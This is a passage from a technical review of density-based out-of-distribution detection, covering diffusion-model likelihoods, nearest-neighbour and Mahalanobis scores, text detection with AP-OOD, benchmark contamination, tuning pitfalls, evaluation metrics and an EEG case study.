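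Another score, TKDL, uses the diffusion model without computing a likelihood. It measures how well the model predicts noise when conditioned on each of the classifier's top five classes, and passes the five errors through a softmax. It gets 80.93% on ImageNet-200, close to the result for nearest neighbours. Like softmax confidence, it compares classes with each other, so its success is little evidence about the density.

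### A more favourable result and why it differs

A few months earlier, *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* had tested nearly the same method and reached a more favorable conclusion, that likelihood in feature space is powerful and reliable. Its model, RDM, is also a diffusion model with a probability-flow likelihood. The ID data were ImageNet, and the OOD data were textures, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O.

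The table gives average AUROC for six networks trained on labelled images. The conditional version also takes the classifier's predicted class as input.

| Network | RDM | Conditional RDM | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 95.18% | 96.35% | 92.51% | 96.02% |
| Swin | 91.58% | 91.97% | 92.16% | 92.16% |
| DeiT | 82.93% | 83.79% | 85.53% | 85.03% |
| RepVGG | 82.01% | 83.35% | 87.80% | 86.07% |
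| ResNet-50d | 83.22% | 84.12% | 89.70% | 88.33% |
| BiT | 81.72% | 82.83% | 85.16% | 86.62% |

The favourable conclusion rests mostly on the first row, where the likelihood beats nearest neighbours and, with class information, slightly beats the Mahalanobis score. On the other five networks, the likelihood does worse than both simpler scores, with or without class information. On networks trained without labels, RDM and nearest neighbours perform about equally with DINO and DINOv2, and nearest neighbours perform better with MAE.

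The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because much of the difference comes from the encoder. RDM does worst on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50d, and Järve and colleagues used only a convolutional network. These networks set negative activations to zero, so their feature values pile up there, which is hard for a smooth density model to fit. They also often have more features than transformers, but that can't explain the problem with a ResNet-18, which has only 512.

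The encoder can't fully explain the difference in results, because RDM gets 83% on ResNet-50d features, far above any log-likelihood result on ImageNet-200. The test sets also differ, but both studies include textures and iNaturalist, on which the log-likelihood got only 71.38% and 62.19% respectively for ImageNet-200. The remaining difference is the estimator, and Järve and colleagues' model probably fitted ImageNet-200 badly. Running RDM on their ResNet-18 features would show whether the estimator is responsible.

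### When a crude estimate beats a detailed one

Nearest neighbours are a crude substitute for a density, and the methods that use them work in different coordinates from the diffusion models they are compared with. Their better results therefore don't quite show that density is the wrong thing to estimate, or that diffusion models estimate it badly.

The kernel density estimate in Järve and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments should rank inputs almost exactly by distance to the nearest training image. With n training images and Gaussian kernels of bandwidth h, the log density lies, up to a constant, between −d²/(2h²) and −d²/(2h²) + log n, where d is the distance to the nearest image. Their bandwidth was 0.1, and log 50,000 is 10.8, so all the other images together can affect the result no more than a change of 0.22 in d² would. That change is tiny compared with the typical squared distance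 between two random training images, which averages 1,024 if each of their standardised features has variance 1.

The diffusion model gets 59.61% on CIFAR-10, while the nearest-neighbour score gets 90.64%. One looks at the closest image and the other at an image somewhat further away, but that can hardly explain a 31-point gap. The more likely cause is that the nearest-neighbour score scales the features to length 1. This changes the density, so the diffusion model was estimating a different and possibly less useful one. Training the diffusion model only on the directions of the feature vectors would be a fairer test.

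A more direct test of whether density matters is to improve the density estimate and see whether detection improves too. The evidence from such tests conflicts. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* trained many diffusion models on DINOv2 features with random settings, and the models that gave held-out ID data a higher likelihood also detected better. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* found that detection got worse as likelihood rose during training. Perhaps improving a poor estimate helps detection while the model is learning where the data are, but stops helping once the model starts to learn finer detail that OOD inputs share. This is a guess, and testing both kinds of model on the same features would be worthwhile.

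A score's success is weak evidence that it works by approximating the density. A nearest-neighbour score would also do well if unfamiliar inputs simply tended to lie further from the training data.

### Text

A language model gives each token (a word or word fragment) its own feature vector. The usual approach is to average a text's vectors and fit a Gaussian to the averages. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) show in *AP-OOD* that averaging can lose the difference between ID and OOD texts. Suppose every ID text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to zero, so no density over the averages can separate them.

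AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, token z_s gets a weight proportional to exp(β·w·z_s), where β controls how much more weight goes to tokens that point along w. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the ID tokens have products of 2 and −2 with w, and the weighted average of these products is 1.93. The OOD tokens both have products of 0, so their average is 0. AP-OOD computes such averages for many directions and sums the squared differences between them and the same averages over the whole training set. If β is 0 and the directions are chosen to match the covariance matrix, this sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

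Hofmann and colleagues tested it on two models. For a model that summarises BBC news articles, the OOD data were other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. For an English–French translation model, they were eight other collections of text. The table gives average FPR95. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map ID data close to one point. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own output is.

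| Score | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.21% | 77.08% |
| Nearest neighbours | 60.56% | 80.27% |
| Mahalanobis | 39.69% | 80.49% |
| Deep SVDD | 27.84% | 83.12% |
| AP-OOD | 4.67% | 75.25% |

On summarisation, changing what goes into the density estimate produces a very large gain, while the more flexible nearest-neighbour score does worse than a single Gaussian. Translation remains largely unsolved, although AP-OOD improves to 70.37% when it uses features of the model's output instead of its input.

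Perplexity is the closest score in the table to a likelihood, but it measures the likelihood of the output given the input, so it can miss a strange article whose summary is very predictable. Perplexity's AUROC for detecting articles from CNN and the Daily Mail was 41.65%, worse than guessing.

Hofmann and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty for large general-purpose language models. It is unclear which distribution p_in should refer to, because developers train these models in several stages on different data, much of it secret.

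### The case against density

*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin et al., 2026) argues that detectors should drop density because it ties them to one training set. For every task, its method, UFCOD, uses the same diffusion model, trained on celebrity faces. UFCOD adds noise to an image at ten levels and records the model's noise predictions ε_t. It summarises these predictions with the sum of ‖ε_t‖² and the sum of ‖ε_{t+1} − ε_t‖², which measures how much the predictions change between levels. A new task needs only 80 to 150 ID images for comparison.

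UFCOD's average AUROC over twelve pairs of datasets was 93.7%, against 58.0% for plain likelihood. But the likelihood model in that comparison was trained only on CIFAR-10, even when the ID data were house numbers (SVHN) or faces. In a fairer comparison in the appendix, where the likelihood model was trained on SVHN and SVHN was the ID data, plain likelihood equals or beats UFCOD on three of four OOD datasets. UFCOD keeps an advantage where OOD data get higher likelihoods than ID data. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, for example, its AUROC is 95.1%, against 4.6% for likelihood.

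The distinction between geometry and density also breaks down in UFCOD's own formula. If f is an image's pair of numbers and f_i are those of the reference images, the score, with its sign turned so that higher means more ID, is

S = T · log Σᵢ exp(−‖f − fᵢ‖/T).

This is T times the logarithm of a kernel density estimate with bandwidth T, up to a constant, so it ranks images exactly as an estimated density over two features would.

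Li, Qin and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on features from one diffusion model. A mixture of Gaussians, which they classify as a density method, averaged 83.9% over four pairs. Nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance, which they classify as geometry methods, got 83.7% and 84.5%. Their own scoring function got 86.9%, but it used two features while the others used six. In a separate test, switching from six features to these two raised its result by 3.4 points, so the choice of features could account for the whole lead.

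Their explanation for why the features work is also doubtful. They argue that noise predictions are larger for images outside the diffusion model's training data. Yet in their measurements, the average is largest for the faces the model was trained on, at 5.62, compared with 4.21 for CIFAR-10 and 3.87 for SVHN. The house numbers in SVHN stand out from photographs here because their values fall where the reference images have low density.

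UFCOD shows that a very simple density estimate can work with about a hundred examples if the features are few and well chosen. But two numbers per image don't separate similar datasets well. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 54.7%.

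## How the scores are tested

A test of a density-based score could check whether the score ranks inputs in the same order as the ID density, or whether it separates ID data from some chosen OOD data.

Checking the ranking directly requires the true density, which is known for Morteza and Li's simulated Gaussian mixtures but not for photographs. The closest substitute is the likelihood that a fitted density gives to held-out ID data, but this needs a normalised density, so it can't be used to evaluate the energy score. This likelihood also depends very little on the fitted density's values away from the ID data, where a detector has to work.

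Almost all published tests therefore measure separation, although a score can separate datasets well without following the density.

### The usual protocol

According to *OpenOOD* (2022), researchers commonly treat one whole dataset as ID and several others that share no classes with it as OOD. For CIFAR, many papers use the six OOD sets from the energy score's first tests: textures, SVHN and four sets of scenes. For ImageNet, the usual four are iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Papers report the plain average over the OOD sets.

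That average depends on how many sets of each kind there are. On CIFAR-10, the energy score has an average FPR95 of 33.0% and GEM has 37.2%, but four of the six sets are scenes. If textures, house numbers and scenes each counted for a third, GEM would do better, with an average of 25.7% compared with 38.6% for the energy score.

*OpenOOD* also sorts the test sets by difficulty. Near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in what the images show, while far-OOD sets also look obviously different. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are near-OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an enlarged version, notes that most test sets in the literature are far-OOD, so earlier papers put less weight on the harder problem. It also keeps the OOD data for training, validation and testing strictly separate. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still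 follows the v1.5 protocol, with ten ImageNet networks.

For image classification, *OpenOOD* defines OOD by labels. A photograph of a cat taken through a faulty lens does not count as OOD for a classifier trained to recognize cats, however low its density. A detector whose score followed the density perfectly would reject some such images, but these benchmarks do not count these rejections as correct.

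### OOD images that show ID objects

Keeping the ID and OOD classes separate is hard when the ID data cover 1,000 classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked for objects from ImageNet's classes in 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet. The table gives the share of images that contained such an object, leaving out unclear cases.

| OOD dataset | Images showing an ImageNet object |
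|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping class lists, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others come from individual pictures, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

A perfect detector would accept 95% of the images that show an ImageNet object and reject the rest, giving an FPR95 of about 57% on Places. In the ImageNet tests of Peng and colleagues, ConjNorm got 48.99% on Places with a ResNet-50, and ReAct got 33.85%. If their Places images are the same as those behind the 57% figure, both detectors reject many images that contain ImageNet objects, and the test counts those rejections as correct.

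The errors can also penalise a better network. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox with oranges in the background. The test treated the picture as out-of-distribution because flying foxes are not an ImageNet class, although oranges are. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the test counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 was scored as correctly rejecting the image because it predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

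Removing the faulty images from the samples greatly lowered FPR95, but by different amounts for different scores. With a vision transformer on Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the top softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis score's lead was therefore larger than the uncleaned sets had shown.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a new test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by eye. For one pre-trained vision transformer, ViM, which combines features and logits, was the best method on the older sets. The Mahalanobis score was best on NINCO, and the relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. These changes in rank are weaker evidence about contamination than the before-and-after comparison, because NINCO also contains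 different kinds of objects from the older sets.

Testing each class separately reveals failures that an average hides. The best combination on NINCO, the Mahalanobis score with a vision transformer, has a mean FPR95 of 27.5%. But it accepts 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they confuse with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues add 17 kinds of plain synthetic image that any detector should reject. With a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image. This is worrying because a covered or broken camera produces such images.

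Cleaner test sets have not fully replaced the old ones. OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet includes both NINCO, a cleaner set, and SSB-hard, in which two in five images show an object from an ImageNet class.

### The same score on different networks

Three papers give an average FPR95 for the energy score with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

| Paper | Network | OOD sets | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
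| Liu and colleagues | WideResNet | 6 | 51.04% | 33.01% |
| Peng and colleagues | DenseNet | 6 | 48.73% | 26.55% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 5 | 59.01% | 36.91% |

The energy score's results vary by 10 points across networks, even with the same formula. A new method that got 30% on a ResNet-18 would look better than the energy score on that network but worse than the energy score on the DenseNet. The gain over softmax varies less, from 18 to 22 points, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers.

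The test sets also differ. Zhang and colleagues use one version of the LSUN scenes, while the others use two. Results also differ between networks on the same images. The energy score's FPR95 on SVHN is 35.59% with the WideResNet and 54.41% with the ResNet-18, but the ResNet-18 does better on iSUN and Places365.

Even when one paper compares two methods directly, the lead it finds may not carry over to another network. On CIFAR-100, ConjNorm beats nearest neighbours by 13.25 points with Peng and colleagues' DenseNet and by 7.75 points with their ResNet-50. With Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-34, the lead is 1.79 points (62.84% against 64.63%), and more than three-quarters of it comes from iSUN. The choice of test sets explains little of the difference, because dropping the extra LSUN set from the DenseNet results would still leave a lead of more than 10 points. Three people worked on both papers,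 so unfamiliarity with the implementation probably doesn't explain it either.

The NINCO results show how much the choice among density-based scores depends on the network. The table gives the mean FPR95 over the 64 classes. "Pre-trained" means the network was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset.

| Network | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
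|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pre-trained | 51.9% | 36.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 62.7% |
| SwinV2-B, pre-trained | 51.1% | 40.0% | 62.8% | 53.8% | 61.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pre-trained | 47.2% | 43.3% | 49.6% | 42.4% | 51.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 60.6% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.4% | 77.9% | 85.9% | 69.5% | 77.9% |

Pre-training alone changes the energy score's result on a ConvNeXt from 89.1% to 43.3%. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the most reliable of the four density-based scores here, but it does worse than plain softmax on SwinV2-B. More recently, *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) tested the OpenOOD methods on a ViT-B/16 and found that the relative and plain Mahalanobis scores were the best existing ones, with average FPR95s of 43.40% and 44.43%. In Peng and colleagues' earlier comparison on a ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis score performed worst.

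Most comparisons come from papers that propose a score of their own. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the most recent nearly independent comparison. It tests 21 post-hoc detectors, including the energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. Krumpl and colleagues developed one of the 21, ATS, but it isn't the subject of the paper. All 56 networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and they differ only in their training recipe. The eight OOD sets range from NINCO to handwritten digits.

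Krumpl and colleagues then split the variation in AUROC by source. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of it. The interaction between network and detector accounted for 21%, more than either did alone, which means that a change of training recipe helps some detectors and hurts others. When the near-OOD sets, on which every detector struggles, were excluded, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

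SCALE, which rescales a network's activations before computing the energy score, ranked best on average across the 56 networks. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers, came second. No plain density score reached the top five, although NNGuide, which multiplies energy by similarity to the nearest neighbours, did. SCALE and ReAct did well on the standard ResNet-50 but much worse on some other networks. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that both detectors had been fitted to that one network. For networks with heavily modified training, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, including nearest neighbours and the relative Mahalanobis distance.

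### Settings chosen with OOD data

Many scores require choosing a setting, such as ConjNorm's norm p, the number of neighbours k, or the layer that supplies the features. Peng and colleagues chose p using images from Tiny ImageNet as OOD data. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out that such tuning data often belong to the benchmark itself.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) computed the Mahalanobis score at every layer of a ResNet-18 on images of skin lesions, with ink marks as the OOD feature, and found that conclusions about the score were highly sensitive to choices such as the layer. The paper then reports each method with its best setting for each kind of artefact. This compares the methods on equal terms, but a hospital that doesn't know which artefact to expect could not choose settings this way.

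In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much such tuning inflates results. They fitted a detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, which is the usual check. They then fitted it on the other OOD datasets and tested it on the same images. The difference between the two results is the gain from having seen that dataset. The table gives AUROC, averaged over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

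| What the fit can adjust | ImageNet, dataset seen | ImageNet, dataset unseen | CIFAR-100, dataset seen | CIFAR-100, dataset unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Weights on 13 statistics | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Weights on all features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

The baseline score has no adjustable parameters. It is the ratio between the distance to the nearest class and the variance of the distances to all classes. On CIFAR-100, fitting a weight for every feature seems to raise AUROC by almost 14 points, but it lowers AUROC by 6 points on an unseen dataset. The weights are specific to the dataset used to fit them, and testing on held-out images from that dataset can't reveal this. On ImageNet, some of the gain remains on unseen data.

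The only constant in the table is the weight on MahaVar's variance term. When Lee and Kang chose it on the one dataset OpenOOD sets aside for validation, they found no inflation on either benchmark. ConjNorm's p is also a single number chosen on a separate dataset, so its tuning is probably fairly harmless, though this wasn't tested. The Mahalanobis score's early results on SVHN are more suspect, because that version used a weight for each layer and fitted those weights separately for each OOD dataset.

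Tuning is possible without any OOD data. One approach makes artificial OOD images by perturbing ID images in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, but the size of the perturbation is then another setting to choose.

### When AUROC and FPR95 disagree

FPR95 measures errors at one threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds, so two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently in use. Suppose one detector scores 10% of OOD inputs above every ID input and the rest below every ID input. Its AUROC is 90% and its FPR95 is 10%. A second detector scores every OOD input just above the lowest 10% of ID inputs. Its AUROC is also 90%, but its FPR95 is 100%, because the FPR95 threshold rejects only the lowest 5% of ID inputs and so accepts every OOD input.

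FPR95 and AUROC can therefore rank two methods differently when the differences are small. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, ConjNorm has a slightly better FPR95 than nearest neighbours (28.56% against 29.15%) but a slightly worse AUROC (94.52% against 94.55%). Liu and colleagues also report AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the share of accepted inputs that are ID as the threshold varies. The energy score has a slightly worse AUPR than softmax on CIFAR-10 (97.83% against 97.92%), although its FPR95 is 18 points better. AUPR depends on how many ID and OOD images the test contains, which makes it harder to compare across papers.

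FPR95 is more relevant if the detector will run at the 95% threshold, while AUROC is more useful for judging a ranking before anyone has chosen a threshold.

### What a threshold guarantees

A threshold set on ID data controls only how often the detector rejects ID inputs, and that control is approximate. If the usual threshold is set with 1,000 ID inputs, between 93.6% and 96.4% of future ID inputs will usually pass.

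The usual threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs but guarantees nothing about OOD inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier proof of this by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. Unless a score almost determines the input, many different inputs share each score. Shifting probability among inputs with the same score produces a new distribution whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the ID data. For example, if the ID data are standard normal, replacing every value with its absolute value does this, because the density depends only on the distance from zero. The threshold then accepts 95% of the OOD inputs too. Jaziri and colleagues show that at least two such distributions always exist, and that the score can't be used to distinguish them from each other either.

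FPR95 also doesn't measure what share of rejected inputs are OOD, because that depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 33%, like the energy score on the WideResNet. It rejects 67 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only 12% of the rejected inputs are OOD. If half of all inputs were OOD, 93% of the rejected inputs would be OOD.

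### Searching for inputs that a detector wrongly accepts

A fixed test set contains only the OOD images that someone collected, so Yoon and colleagues search for others that the detector accepts. Their method, EvG, uses a generator g that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. One generator rotates, shifts, scales and shears a test image, and another changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A third is StyleGAN2, an image-generating network that they trained on the OOD dataset to produce new images of the same kind.

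EvG draws values of z with probability proportional to exp(S(g(z))/T), where S(g(z)) is the detector's score for the image g(z) and T is a temperature. When T is small, nearly all the probability lies on the images that the detector scores as most in-distribution. The search needs only the detector's output. It moves through values of z at random, so it can leave a local peak and find a higher one, and it keeps the highest-scoring image.

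The table gives AUROC for four detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The first column of results uses ordinary SVHN images, and the others use images that the search found. CSI combines several scores from a network trained without labels.

| Detector | SVHN | Geometric changes | Colour changes | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
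| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| Glow likelihood | 6.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first three detectors perform almost equally well on SVHN, but their results differ widely in the search. The Mahalanobis score, whose settings were tuned on OOD validation images, gives many of the generated house numbers a higher score than it gives most CIFAR-10 photographs.

These results cover the worst images that a search can find, so they don't measure how often a detector fails on ordinary inputs. Such images may never appear unless someone is trying to fool the detector. Still, the search is a better test of the claim that density-based scores follow the ID density. If they did, and house numbers had almost no ID density, changing the colour or angle of a house number should never make it score like a photograph.

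### A test on brain recordings

Nearly all of these tests use photographs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Its main dataset, TUAB, contains recordings from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists labelled normal or abnormal. The OOD data are the same test recordings with a technical fault added, such as a wrong sampling rate or electrodes in the wrong order. Because the researchers add the faults themselves, they know which inputs are OOD and can vary how severe the faults are.

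The energy score uses a classifier trained on the normal and abnormal labels. The other scores use a continuous flow trained on the recordings alone. The table gives AUROC for one severe version of each fault.

| Fault | Energy | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 45.1% | 14.3% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 98.9% |
| All channels shuffled | 39.1% | 82.3% | 72.6% | 74.8% | 94.2% |
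| Different reference electrodes | 62.1% | 94.0% | 91.9% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Slow waves removed | 68.4% | 36.7% | 54.6% | 54.4% | 87.2% |
| Fast waves removed | 53.6% | 1.6% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 99.0% |

The likelihood reversal also occurs here, as the entropy argument predicts. Removing the fast waves or doubling the sampling rate makes a recording smoother, and the flow gives smoother recordings a higher density. SITN does best throughout. Results on a second dataset were similar, though DoSE was narrowly ahead in two conditions. Bomatter and Gouk are among SITN's inventors, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

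The energy score performs close to chance on most faults. Bomatter and Gouk suggest that classifier-based scores look better on image benchmarks because those benchmarks test detection of new classes and often let methods use extra OOD data. The number of classes may also matter, because a classifier with two classes needs to learn much less about its inputs than one with 1,000, which leaves less information for a score to use.

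They also measured whether detection helps the diagnosis. The classifier was right on 80.5% of ordinary recordings, but on only 67.5% of a mix of ordinary recordings and an equal number with the wrong sampling rate. They set SITN's threshold on ID data to reject 1% of ordinary recordings, and SITN rejected 1.5% of them in the test. On the mixed data, it rejected almost all the faulty recordings and brought accuracy back to 80.7%. Rejecting recordings with low softmax confidence raised accuracy on the mixed data to only 69.3%. On ordinary recordings, it raised accuracy to 83.8% because it removed cases that were difficult but familiar.

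Image benchmarks mix OOD detection with the detection of difficult images. In Krumpl and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the top softmax probability had an AUROC of 90.72% when the network had classified the ID images correctly, but only 67.70% when it had misclassified them. For nearest neighbours, the figures were 89.13% and 83.96%. Some of the apparent OOD detection by softmax is therefore detection of difficult images, and a density-based score can have a lower AUROC than softmax on a benchmark partly because it doesn't detect difficult images.
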